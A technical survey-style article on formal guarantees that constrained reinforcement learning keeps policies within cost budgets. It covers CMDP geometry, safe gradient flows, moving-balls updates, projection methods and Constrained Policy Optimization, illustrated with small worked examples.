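# Guarantees that constrained reinforcement learning stays within its safety limits

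## The constrained learning problem and what it means to stay feasible

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act in a sequence of situations. At each step the program observes a state, picks an action, collects a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, to each step and seeks the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost does not exceed a fixed limit. The usual examples are autonomous driving and robotics, where the cost counts collisions or penalises speed.

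A formal guarantee for such a learner is a proof that its policy stays within the budget. The proof might cover the final policy or every policy the learner produces during training, and it depends on assumptions about the environment and the learner.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and its standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of the same name. A CMDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a budget d. Every policy has an expected discounted reward and an expected discounted cost:

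R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. The difference C(π) − d is the constraint residual, which is negative when C(π) is below the limit d and positive when the policy violates the constraint. The feasible set consists of the policies whose residual is zero or less. Some authors use fixed-length episodes instead of discounting, and some write the constraint as a lower bound on a utility.

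In a simple example with one state, each episode consists of one choice between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0. The budget is d = 0.4. If p is the probability of the risky action, then R = p and C = p, so the feasible policies are those with p ≤ 0.4, and the best of them has p = 0.4. Because the budget limits only the average cost, the best policy still takes the risky action in 40% of episodes on average.

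### The shape of the feasible set

How hard it is to stay inside the feasible set depends on its shape, and the shape depends on how one describes a policy. One description records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This is the occupancy measure:

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward is the sum of q(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in q. The frequencies must satisfy only linear conditions. None can be negative, and the total for each state must match the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives these conditions for fixed-length episodes and calls the convexity and compactness of the resulting space essential to the analysis of CMDPs.

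With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the budget cuts off part of it along another flat face. The remaining set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme, and dividing q(s, a) by the total over all actions in state s recovers the action probabilities. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that an optimum exists whenever a feasible policy does, because the polytope is compact and the objective is continuous.

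The linear programme needs known transition probabilities and one variable per state–action pair, which rules it out for most large problems. Training instead adjusts the parameters θ of a policy, typically the weights of a neural network, and the set of feasible θ is generally not convex. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a process that has two decision states. In the first state, the policy either leaves, at no cost, or continues to the second. There it either acts correctly, for a reward of 1, or slips. The constraint is a utility of at least 0.9, which is the same as a cost of at most 0.1 if each slip costs 1. The expected cost is then the probability of continuing times the probability of slipping.

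One policy continues with probability 10/11 and slips with probability 1/11, and another has these probabilities swapped. Each has an expected cost of 10/121, about 0.083, so both are feasible. Ding and colleagues write the policies in softmax form, which turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities and is the usual last layer of a network that chooses among discrete actions. In that form, the parameters of one policy are the negatives of the other's. Halfway between them, every parameter is zero and every action has probability 0.5, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, well over the budget.

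Averaging the two occupancy measures, by contrast, is equivalent to tossing a coin before each episode to choose which policy to run, and the expected cost stays at 0.083. Averaging the parameters creates a third policy, which continues often enough and slips often enough to exceed the budget. A learner that moves in a straight line from one safe network to another can therefore pass through unsafe ones.

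### Why the best policy lies on the boundary

Convexity also implies that every constrained optimum has cost exactly d in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that at least one policy is feasible and every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds the budget. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

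Suppose, to the contrary, that some constrained optimum has cost below d. Let q₀ be its occupancy measure, and let q₁ be that of an unconstrained optimum, whose cost exceeds d by assumption. Then q₁ earns strictly more reward than q₀, since otherwise q₀ would itself be an unconstrained optimum within the budget, and the assumption excludes that. Now move a small fraction ε of the way from q₀ to q₁:

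q = (1 − ε) q₀ + ε q₁

By convexity, q is the occupancy measure of some policy. By linearity, its reward is higher than that of q₀ for every positive ε. Its cost stays within the budget as long as

ε ≤ (d − C(q₀)) / (C(q₁) − C(q₀)),

and the right-hand side is a positive number. So a feasible policy exists that earns more than the supposed optimum, which is a contradiction.

In the two-action example, if the supposed optimum is p = 0.3 and the unconstrained optimum is p = 1, the permitted fraction is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Moving one seventh of the way from 0.3 to 1 gives exactly p = 0.4.

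The theorem needs its assumption about unconstrained optima because, if the policy with the highest reward overall already meets the cost limit, the constraint does not bind and the optimum can lie in the interior of the feasible set. The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state. Fan and colleagues extend it to parametrised policies, provided some parameter setting attains the same constrained maximum. Every global maximiser then has cost d, though the parametrisation may create additional local optima at other costs.

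A local version explains why training pushes policies outwards. At a strictly feasible policy where the gradients of reward and cost point in broadly the same direction, a small step that uses up a fraction β of the spare budget raises reward. To first order, Fan and colleagues show, the gain is

β |C − d| (∇R · ∇C) / ‖∇C‖²

At p = 0.3 the two gradients are equal, so closing half the gap to the budget gains 0.05. Fan and colleagues designed an algorithm to aim for the boundary, but ordinary reward maximisation already leads there whenever reward and cost rise together.

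A learner that estimates cost from data can mistake a policy just over the boundary for a feasible one. A policy with p = 0.45 violates the budget of 0.40, but its average cost over a batch of 100 episodes is within the budget about 18 per cent of the time.

### Multiplier, KKT point, Slater gap and smoothness

Many algorithms replace the constraint with a price. They form the Lagrangian

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

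where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost, and adjust both the policy and the price during training. In the example the Lagrangian equals (1 − λ) p + 0.4 λ. With a price below 1 the best response is p = 1, and with a price above 1 it is p = 0. At a price of exactly 1 every p scores 0.4. The correct multiplier is therefore 1, but even the correct price does not single out p = 0.4, a fact that returns in the study of Lagrangian methods.

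The multiplier also measures how much the best attainable reward changes with the budget. Raising d from 0.4 to 0.5 raises that reward by 0.1, or one unit of reward per unit of budget. A designer may tighten the budget by a safety margin τ to absorb error. In general, an inequality in the work of Ding and colleagues implies that this lowers the best attainable reward by at least λτ, where λ is the optimal multiplier.

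A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is a feasible policy at which the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum hold:

∇R = λ ∇C,  λ ≥ 0,  λ (C − d) = 0

In the interior, the last condition requires λ = 0, so the reward gradient must be zero. On the boundary, if λ is positive, reward and cost rise fastest in the same direction, so no small step improves reward to first order without also adding cost. A KKT point may not be the best policy, because the feasible set is not convex in the parameters and reward is not concave in them, so proving that an algorithm reaches a KKT point is weaker than proving that it reaches the optimum.

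The Slater gap measures how far below the budget the safest policy can bring the cost. In the example, the safest policy is p = 0 and the gap is 0.4. A positive gap keeps the optimal multiplier finite. If some policy π₀ has cost at least ξ below the budget, Ding and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier is at most the best constrained reward minus R(π₀), divided by ξ. For the example this gives (0.4 − 0)/0.4 = 1, which is the multiplier's true value. When the gap is tiny, the bound becomes huge, and guarantees that depend on 1/ξ become very weak. A positive gap also yields strong duality, which means that the dual problem over multipliers has the same optimal value as the original problem. This holds even though the original problem is non-convex, because it can be rewritten as a linear programme.

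Smoothness limits how quickly a gradient can change. If the gradient of C changes by at most L times the distance moved in parameter space, then for any step Δ

C(θ + Δ) ≤ C(θ) + ∇C(θ) · Δ + (L/2) ‖Δ‖²

The right-hand side depends only on the current cost, the current gradient and L, so a learner can certify a step before taking it. In the example, if p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), then L is about 0.096. Starting from p = 0.3, the learner can use the inequality to certify any increase in θ up to 0.433, slightly less than the 0.442 that would reach the true boundary.

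With general-purpose constants, the guarantee covers only much smaller steps. When the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and costs lie between 0 and 1, Ding and colleagues use γ|A|/(1 − γ)³ in place of L/2, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.99, this is nearly two million. The proof remains valid, but a learner that took only the tiny steps it certifies would hardly change its policy.

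### Safe policies and safe states

The feasible set of a CMDP is a set of policies. In research closer to control engineering, a "safe set" is a set of states, and the state x must satisfy the constraint h(x) ≤ 0 at every time step, not just on average.

A state can meet the condition now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits something. The safe state set therefore contains only those states from which some policy can avoid forbidden states forever. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of feasibility for the constraint that an algorithm actually works with, which usually looks only finitely many steps ahead. A state is "initially feasible" if some policy satisfies that constraint starting from it. It is "endlessly feasible" if, in addition, every later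 state is initially feasible, whichever constraint-satisfying policies the learner picks along the way. Yang and colleagues prove that the union of the endlessly feasible regions over all permissible constraints contains exactly the states from which some policy keeps h(x) ≤ 0 forever.

Each policy has its own feasible region, the set of states from which it stays safe. This region always lies inside the largest feasible region, as *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. A half-trained policy can therefore fail from a state where a better policy would have stayed safe. Yang and colleagues describe a typical learner's region as small at first, when the parameters are random, and growing during training.

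A set is forward invariant if a process that starts in it never leaves. The process is the system moving through time under a policy when the set contains states, and the parameter vector moving through training under an update rule when it contains policies. Proving one kind of invariance does not prove the other. For example, a learner that keeps p = 0.4 through a thousand updates never leaves the feasible set of policies, but it still takes the risky action in about 40 per cent of its episodes.

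The two notions coincide when forbidden states cost 1, all other states cost 0, and the budget is zero. A policy is then feasible exactly when its probability of ever entering a forbidden state is zero. But no policy can have a cost below zero, so the Slater gap is zero, and every CMDP guarantee that divides by the gap no longer applies.

### From feasible on average to safe on every trajectory

Suppose that update k produces pₖ = 0.4 + 0.4/k in one training run of the two-action example and pₖ = 0.4 − 0.4/k in another. Both runs converge to the optimum, but the first violates the budget after every update, by a shrinking amount, while the second never violates it. A theorem that guarantees only convergence to a feasible optimum covers both. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, define last-iterate convergence as the reward shortfall and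 the positive part of the violation both tending to zero. This definition does not require a learner that has become feasible to remain so, which matters most when the learner acts in the real world while it trains.

The guarantees in the literature can be ranked by strength. An iterate is the policy after a given update, and K is the number of iterates.

| Guarantee | Condition on the iterates π₁, π₂, …, π_K | Run of the example that meets it but not the next one |
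|---|---|---|
| Feasible on average | the average of C(πₖ) − d is at most 0, or its positive part tends to 0 | p alternates between 0 and 0.8 |
| Feasible in the last iterate | max(0, C(π_K) − d) tends to 0 as K grows | pₖ = 0.4 + 0.4/k |
| Feasible at every iterate | C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k | p = 0.4 throughout |
| Safe along every trajectory | no episode of any πₖ contains a forbidden state or action | none; p = 0 throughout meets all four |

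An average guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the past iterates at random and runs it. Ding and colleagues prove that the average violation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates. A user would naturally deploy the last iterate, but the average guarantee does not establish that this policy satisfies the constraints. Müller and colleagues attribute this gap to the algorithms, because the standard Lagrangian scheme oscillates around the optimum and converges only on average.

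The rows are ordered by safety alone. A learner that stays at p = 0 satisfies every row but earns no reward, so a useful theorem must also bound the loss of reward. A certificate for the finished policy is not enough to satisfy the last row, because it does not cover the policies used earlier in training.

Two sums turn these distinctions into numbers. The first lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones:

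Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)

The second, called strong violation, counts only the excesses:

Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

Over 1,000 episodes, the run that alternates between 0 and 0.8 has a first sum of 0 and a second sum of 200. Its reward averages 0.4, which is the optimum, so it appears to have learned perfectly when cancellation is allowed, even though it breaks the budget every second episode. Müller and colleagues use this alternating pattern to explain why zero regret (no accumulated shortfall in reward and no accumulated violation) can occur even when learning is unsafe. The run pₖ = 0.4 + 0.4/k has a strong violation of only about 3 over the same 1,000 episodes.

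Many theorems show that strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Suppose the total is at most 100 over 10,000 episodes. Then at most 1,000 episodes can exceed the budget by 0.1 or more, so serious violations are uncommon. But a learner could also reach that total by exceeding the budget by 0.01 in every episode.

Feasibility at every iterate requires a strong violation of exactly zero. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require this to hold with high probability over the randomness of the data. They assume that the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the budget. Without such a policy, the learner would have to choose its first policy with no information about the environment, so nothing would ensure that its choice was feasible.

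## Proofs that a feasible policy stays feasible when gradients are exact

The simplest proofs that a feasible policy stays feasible assume that the learner knows the true values of C(θ), ∇C(θ) and ∇R(θ) at its current parameters θ. A learner that works from sampled episodes has only estimates of these values, but the assumption makes it possible to study the geometry of the feasible set without accounting for sampling error. It is then enough to prove that a given rule for updating θ, started at a feasible policy, produces only feasible policies. Below, V(θ) = C(θ) − d is the constraint residual.

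### The safe gradient flow

Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, devised such a rule for constrained optimisation in general and called it the safe gradient flow. In a flow, the parameters move continuously along a differential equation instead of jumping from one update to the next. At every instant their velocity ξ solves a quadratic programme:

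minimise ½ ‖ξ − ∇R(θ)‖²  subject to  ∇C(θ) · ξ ≤ −α V(θ)

The product ∇C · ξ is the rate at which expected cost rises. The parameters follow the reward gradient as closely as they can while keeping this rate within a limit proportional to the spare budget. If α = 2 and the cost is 0.1 below budget, cost may rise at a rate of at most 0.2. The limit is zero at the boundary. It is negative outside the feasible set, so cost has to fall there.

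With a single budget the solution has a formula. Where the reward gradient already respects the limit, ξ = ∇R. Elsewhere the solution subtracts just enough of the cost gradient:

ξ = ∇R − u ∇C,  with  u = (∇R · ∇C + α V) / ‖∇C‖²

The number u acts as a multiplier, but the programme recomputes it at each point, so no earlier value carries over.

In the two-action example, with p itself as the parameter, both gradients equal 1 and the flow is

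dp/dt = min(1, α (0.4 − p))

With α = 10 and a start at p = 0, the probability p of the risky action rises at full speed until p = 0.3. From then on, the gap between p and 0.4 is 0.1 e^(−10(t − 0.3)), which is positive at every finite time, so p approaches 0.4 but never crosses it.

Allibhoy and Cortés derive the programme from control barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a physical system inside a safe region. They treat the parameters as the system's state, the feasible set as the safe region and the multipliers as control inputs, so the same method keeps a policy feasible. They also prove that as α grows without limit, the flow becomes the older projected gradient flow, in which the boundary has no effect until the parameters reach it, and the outward part of their velocity is then removed. In the example, the speed would jump from 1 to 0 at p = 0.4. A finite α smooths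 out that jump, which matters for the proofs.

### Why the flow stays inside, and where it stops

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, add a quadratic term to the constraint:

α V + ∇C · ξ + (β/2) ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,  with β > 0

Setting β = 0 recovers the plain flow. Its permitted velocities fill a half-space, which does not limit how fast the reward gradient can drive motion along the boundary. In the robust flow, the permitted velocities fill a ball, which caps the speed in every direction. In the example with α = 10, β = 1 and p = 0.3, the cap lowers the speed from 1 to 0.73.

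The proof of forward invariance starts from this constraint, rearranged:

dV/dt = ∇C · ξ ≤ −α V − (β/2) ‖ξ‖²

On the boundary, V = 0, so the right-hand side is at most zero and the cost cannot be rising. Mestres and colleagues then apply Nagumo's theorem. Under this theorem, a solution that starts in a closed set stays there if the velocity never points out of the set at its boundary and the differential equation has a unique solution from each starting point.

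Uniqueness of solutions is essential. The equation dx/dt = 3x^(2/3) has zero velocity at x = 0, so the velocity there does not point out of the set x ≤ 0. But x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t³ both solve the equation starting from x = 0, and the second solution leaves the set. This cannot happen if the velocity is locally Lipschitz, meaning that within each small region it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

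The same inequality, dV/dt ≤ −αV, also implies that the residual satisfies V(t) ≤ V(0) e^(−αt). A strictly feasible policy therefore stays strictly feasible. For example, a policy that starts 0.1 below the budget is still at least 0.1 e^(−αt) below it at time t.

The convergence proof uses reward as its measure of progress. The first-order conditions of the quadratic programme give ∇R = (1 + βu) ξ + u ∇C, where u ≥ 0 is positive only if the constraint on ξ holds with equality. Taking the product with ξ and substituting that equality yields

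dR/dt = (1 + βu/2) ‖ξ‖² + α u (d − C)

Both terms are non-negative at a feasible policy, so reward never falls, and it stops rising only where ξ = 0. There, the programme's conditions reduce to ∇R = u ∇C and u (C − d) = 0, which are the KKT conditions. LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard result on quantities that change in only one direction along a flow, then implies that every bounded trajectory converges to the set of KKT points. If those points are isolated, each such trajectory converges to one of them.

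The word "bounded" excludes trajectories in which a softmax policy approaches a deterministic optimum. A softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity, so the parameters never converge. For their learning algorithm, Mestres and colleagues add a second constraint that limits ‖θ‖².

### Constraint qualifications

Both proofs depend on the quadratic programme's solution being Lipschitz continuous in θ. Two conditions on the constraints ensure this. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition requires that, at every feasible point, some direction lowers all the active constraints (those that hold with equality) at once. Two budgets that require a cost of at most 0.4 and at least 0.4 violate this condition, because lowering one residual raises the other. The constant-rank condition requires that small changes in θ neither create nor remove linear dependence among the gradients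 of active constraints. With a single budget, both conditions reduce to requiring that the cost gradient is nonzero on the boundary.

The cost gradient can vanish at the best feasible point. For example, if the learner maximises θ subject to θ³ ≤ 0, the feasible set is θ ≤ 0 and the best point is θ = 0, where the cost gradient 3θ² is zero.

For negative θ, the plain flow stays feasible, since its constraint reduces to ξ ≤ α|θ|/3 and θ rises slowly towards zero. At θ = 0, the constraint becomes 0 · ξ ≤ 0, which every velocity satisfies, so the programme selects ξ = 1, which points out of the feasible set. Just above zero, the constraint requires a velocity of at most −αθ/3, back towards the set. No continuous trajectory can satisfy both conditions, so the differential equation has no solution starting from θ = 0. An algorithm that takes a step of length h from there along the prescribed velocity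 lands at θ = h and violates the constraint.

The robust flow stays at θ = 0, because its constraint there is (β/2) ξ² ≤ 0, which only ξ = 0 satisfies. The learner therefore stops at the true optimum, although that point is not a KKT point, since no finite λ satisfies 1 = λ · 0. The marginal value of relaxing the constraint is infinite there, because the ratio of the gain in the best θ to the increase in the budget grows without limit as the increase shrinks. For example, raising the budget from 0 to 0.001 raises the best θ from 0 to 0.1. The robust constraint also protects the learner only while θ is feasible. For θ between 0 and 2αβ/9, no velocity satisfies it, so an error that pushed θ slightly over the boundary would leave the robust flow undefined, whereas the plain flow would return to the feasible set.

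This failure is common when costs are non-negative and the budget is zero, because every feasible policy then has the lowest possible cost. If the parameters can vary freely, the cost gradient is therefore zero at every feasible θ. The plain flow then places no restriction on a safe policy, and the robust flow keeps the learner at its first safe policy. Mestres and colleagues avoid a zero budget by requiring only that the system stay in the desired states for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

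Recovery from an infeasible start requires further assumptions. Allibhoy and Cortés define an extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition, under which some direction lowers all the active and violated constraints together. If no such condition holds outside the feasible set, the programme may have no solution there.

### From a flow to finite updates

A computer has to take steps, and a step along a safe velocity can overshoot a curved boundary. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an update that allows for the curvature. The step Δ maximises

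∇R · Δ − ‖Δ‖² / (2h)  subject to  α h V + ∇C · Δ + ‖Δ‖² / (2h) ≤ 0

This is the robust flow with β = 1, followed for a time h. It is also a special case of the moving balls method that Auslender, Shefi and Teboulle published in 2010. The permitted steps fill a ball whose centre and radius change with θ, which gives the method its name.

If the cost is L-smooth and h is at most 1/L, three inequalities prove that the update is safe:

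V(θ + Δ) ≤ V + ∇C · Δ + (L/2) ‖Δ‖²  (smoothness)

≤ V + ∇C · Δ + ‖Δ‖² / (2h)  (because L ≤ 1/h)

≤ V − α h V = (1 − αh) V  (the constraint on Δ)

When αh is below 1, a negative residual stays negative. Each update uses at most a fraction αh of the remaining spare budget, so at least (1 − αh)^k of the original remains after k updates. If the residual is positive and the programme has a solution, the same bound ensures that an update reduces the violation by at least a fraction αh.

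In the two-action example with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), L is about 0.096, so h = 10 is small enough. With α = 0.05, each update may use at most half the spare budget. If the budget is 0.4 and p starts at 0.3, p may rise to 0.35, and the update moves it to 0.349. An ordinary gradient step with the same h would move p to 0.78, far over the budget.

The lemma in this conference paper assumes that the reward and cost functions are Lipschitz, with constants L₀ and L₁, and that h is smaller than 1/L₀, 1/L₁ and 1/α. It should instead assume that the functions' gradients are Lipschitz, because the first inequality above needs a bound on how fast the slope changes, and a Lipschitz function only has a bound on the slope itself.

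The difference breaks the result. Let the reward be sin θ and the residual V(θ) = 0.05 − 0.1 cos(10θ). Neither slope exceeds 1, so the lemma as worded permits α = 1 and h = 0.5. At θ = 0 the residual is −0.05 and its gradient is zero, so the update moves to θ = 0.158, where the residual is +0.051. The gradient of V has Lipschitz constant 10, which requires h ≤ 0.1, and with h = 0.1 the residual after the update is −0.045, as the proof guarantees. Mestres and colleagues define L as the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the off-policy paper and show that it is finite if rewards are bounded and the policy class is smooth. The conference paper makes the same assumptions about its policies, so its theorem holds if L is defined that way.

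The lemma also states that a policy is a KKT point exactly when the update leaves it unchanged, and that any limit point of the iterates is a KKT point.

Mestres and colleagues tested the update on robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. They compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization, a trust-region method, and with a Lagrangian method started from two different multipliers. All the methods estimated gradients from episodes. The results are averages over five runs, with the return (total reward) taken over the last 100 updates.

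| Method | Return, point robot | Safe policies | Return, wheeled robot | Safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gradient flow update | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |

The point robot started with a safe policy. Its policies were safe 99.96% of the time over five runs of 1,500 updates each, so about three were unsafe, whereas under the exact-gradient theorem none would be. The wheeled robot started with random parameters, which usually gave an unsafe policy, so its percentage includes the time the method took to reach a safe one. Both percentages were calculated from estimated costs.

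### Momentum

Many optimisers add momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in their current direction and can carry them from a feasible position over the boundary. Gao and Martínez (2026), in *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow*, therefore track position and velocity together. Their safe set contains the position-velocity pairs for which V ≤ 0 and dV/dt ≤ −cV, where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and p = 0.3 in the two-action example, p may rise no faster than 0.1 per unit of time. A quadratic programme makes the smallest change to the optimiser's acceleration that keeps the pair in this set, and they prove that the set is forward invariant.

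They also show how to choose the constants so that the safety constraint does not cancel the benefit of momentum. The convergence rate then scales with 1/√κ instead of 1/κ, where κ is the condition number (the ratio of the objective's largest to smallest curvature). At κ = 100, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01. The analysis, which they illustrate with a two-dimensional example, requires a strongly convex objective and a convex feasible set. A CMDP optimized over the parameters of a neural network generally has neither property, so the result does not yet extend to the policies that most learners train.

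### Projection and line search

A line search is an obvious alternative to a quadratic programme. It follows the reward gradient and shortens the step until the new policy is feasible. This keeps every iterate feasible, but it can stall. Suppose the feasible set is the disc θ₁² + θ₂² ≤ 1 and the reward is θ₁ + θ₂. At (1, 0) the reward gradient is (1, 1), and a step of any length in that direction leaves the disc. The line search stops with a reward of 1, although the best attainable is 1.41. The moving-balls update with α = 1 and h = 0.1 instead goes to (0.990, 0.063), where θ₁² + θ₂² is 0.984 and the reward is 1.053. It can increase the reward because it moves slightly inwards to allow for the curve of the boundary.

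Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, combine the two ideas for cases where the learner can measure safety by running a policy but cannot differentiate the measurement. They store recent parameter changes and the safety value each produced. They use the differences to infer how safety changes along each stored direction, then tighten the constraint by the possible error, (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖² for a smoothness constant ℓ. The update is the combination of stored changes closest to the raw gradient step that satisfies the resulting quadratic bound. If the current policy is safe and ℓ is correct, the next policy is also safe, and by induction so is every later one.

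A line search then chooses how much of this update to take. The permitted updates form a convex set that includes the zero update, so any permitted update is still permitted when shortened. The learner can therefore shorten the step until the training loss falls enough, without making the policy infeasible. Cao and colleagues prove that the loss never rises.

In practice ℓ is unknown, so the algorithm starts with an estimate from the stored samples. It runs each candidate policy and, if the candidate fails the safety test, increases ℓ and computes a new candidate. Because the algorithm keeps only candidates that pass, the accepted policies are protected even when ℓ starts too low. But at each iteration the algorithm also runs the raw gradient step to measure its safety, and that step may well be unsafe. The guarantee covers only the accepted policies, so the tests belong in a simulator. It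 also covers only the scenarios in the test set.

Whether the method can slide along a boundary depends on the directions in its store. If the store holds only the raw gradient step, every available update is a multiple of that step, and at (1, 0) in the disc the projection would stall as the line search does. Cao and colleagues call the lack of new directions a primary limitation.

Their first demonstration fits a network to sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x while its output must stay within ±1.4 at 64 test points. The fitted curve follows the target where the target is within the limits and flattens at the limit elsewhere, with no violations. A network trained with a penalty of weight 1 exceeded the limit, even though that method had access to the constraint's gradient. In the second demonstration, a controller for a simple moving mass learns to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. After 16 epochs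 it had moved towards the expert's behaviour but still stabilised the mass from the states where the original safe controller did, including many from which the expert failed.

### Seeking the boundary from inside

The methods so far treat the budget as a ceiling. The boundary-seeking policy gradient of Fan and colleagues treats it as a target, on the strength of their theorem that the optimum lies on the boundary whenever the budget binds. Each update adds two perpendicular parts:

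∇R − (∇R · ∇C / ‖∇C‖²) ∇C  and  −η V ∇C / (‖∇C‖ + ε)

One is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed, so to first order it raises reward without changing cost. The other moves the cost towards the budget, lowering it when V is positive and raising it when V is negative. Here η sets the strength of the correction, and a small constant ε prevents division by zero.

In continuous time, this velocity satisfies ∇C · ξ = −α′ V, where α′ = η‖∇C‖² / (‖∇C‖ + ε). The safe gradient flow has the same condition with ≤ instead of =, which allows the policy to stay below the budget, whereas the equality drives it to the budget even when that lowers reward. If the risky action in the two-action example had reward −1, the best policy would be p = 0, but the boundary-seeking update would still drive p to 0.4. The update is therefore suitable only where the budget is known to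 bind.

For finite steps with exact gradients, Fan and colleagues prove a recursion for the squared residual. With step size s,

½ V²(next) ≤ ½ V² − μ′ s V² + K s²

where μ′ and K are positive constants. The proof assumes smooth reward and cost, iterates that stay in a bounded region, and a cost gradient whose length has a positive lower bound at every iterate. This last condition is stricter than the constraint qualification for the safe gradient flow, which concerns only the boundary. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, V tends to zero. If instead every step is proportional to 1/√T over T updates, the expected squared residual of a randomly chosen iterate is O(1/√T). The typical residual is the square root of that, so halving it takes about 16 times as many updates.

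Fan and colleagues describe the residual as converging to zero "from either side", meaning that the result holds whether training starts above or below the budget. The phrase does not mean that the residual keeps its sign, which a recursion in V² could not prove because squaring discards the sign.

An update can take a feasible policy over the budget. In the two-action example, ignoring ε, each update multiplies the residual by (1 − sη). With sη = 1.5, p goes from 0.3 to 0.45, then to 0.375 and 0.4125, so every second policy breaks the budget on the way to the optimum. Shrinking the steps eventually ends this overshoot, but not the overshoot caused by curvature. At (1, 0) in the disc, the residual is zero and the update is tangent to the boundary. A step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), where the cost is 1.01 against a budget of 1. A step of s exceeds the budget by s², which becomes small but never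 zero. The residual decays without changing sign only in the continuous-time limit.

The result on reward is also conditional, because Fan and colleagues do not prove that the iterates converge. If they do converge, the limit is a stationary point among policies with cost exactly d, and it is a KKT point if it is also a local maximum over the feasible set. Fan and colleagues tested a version with estimated gradients against two other first-order methods on SafetyPointGoal1, a simulated navigation task. It earned the highest reward and kept its cost close to the limit, while the other two settled at costs well below it.

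## Proofs that bound the overshoot of trust-region and barrier updates

The safe updates described so far need a smoothness constant, which few designers can supply for a neural network. Trust-region methods instead limit how much the action probabilities can change in one update. A new policy can still exceed the budget, but the proofs for these methods bound the excess.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

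Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the method, known as CPO, that several later algorithms modify. CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy π from episodes run under the current policy πₖ. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following πₖ, compared with following πₖ from s onwards. Averaging this advantage over the states and actions of the new policy gives the exact change in cost:

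C(π) − C(πₖ) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),  with s and a from π

The learner has no data on which states π visits, so CPO substitutes the states that πₖ visits and solves a surrogate problem:

maximise E[A_R(s, a)]  subject to  C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ,  with s from πₖ and a from π

Here A_R is the reward advantage, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the same states. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they differ more. The policies with D ≤ δ form the trust region.

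The two-action example has only one state, so the substitution changes nothing and the predicted cost is exact. Starting from p = 0.3 with δ = 0.01, CPO moves to p = 0.366, at the edge of the trust region, and then to exactly 0.4.

The surrogate cost is inaccurate as soon as the policy affects which states it visits. In the two-state process of Ding and colleagues, expected cost is the probability of continuing times the probability of slipping. Suppose an update raises both from 0.30 to 0.35. Ignoring discounting, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.12, but the true cost is 0.35² = 0.1225. If the budget is 0.12, the surrogate constraint allows the update even though the new policy exceeds the budget by 0.0025. More data would not remove the error, because it comes from the change in visited states, not from sampling.

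Achiam and colleagues prove that this error is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The number ε is the largest expected cost advantage in any state, in absolute value, when the new policy chooses the action. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the average distance by √(δ/2), so

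C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

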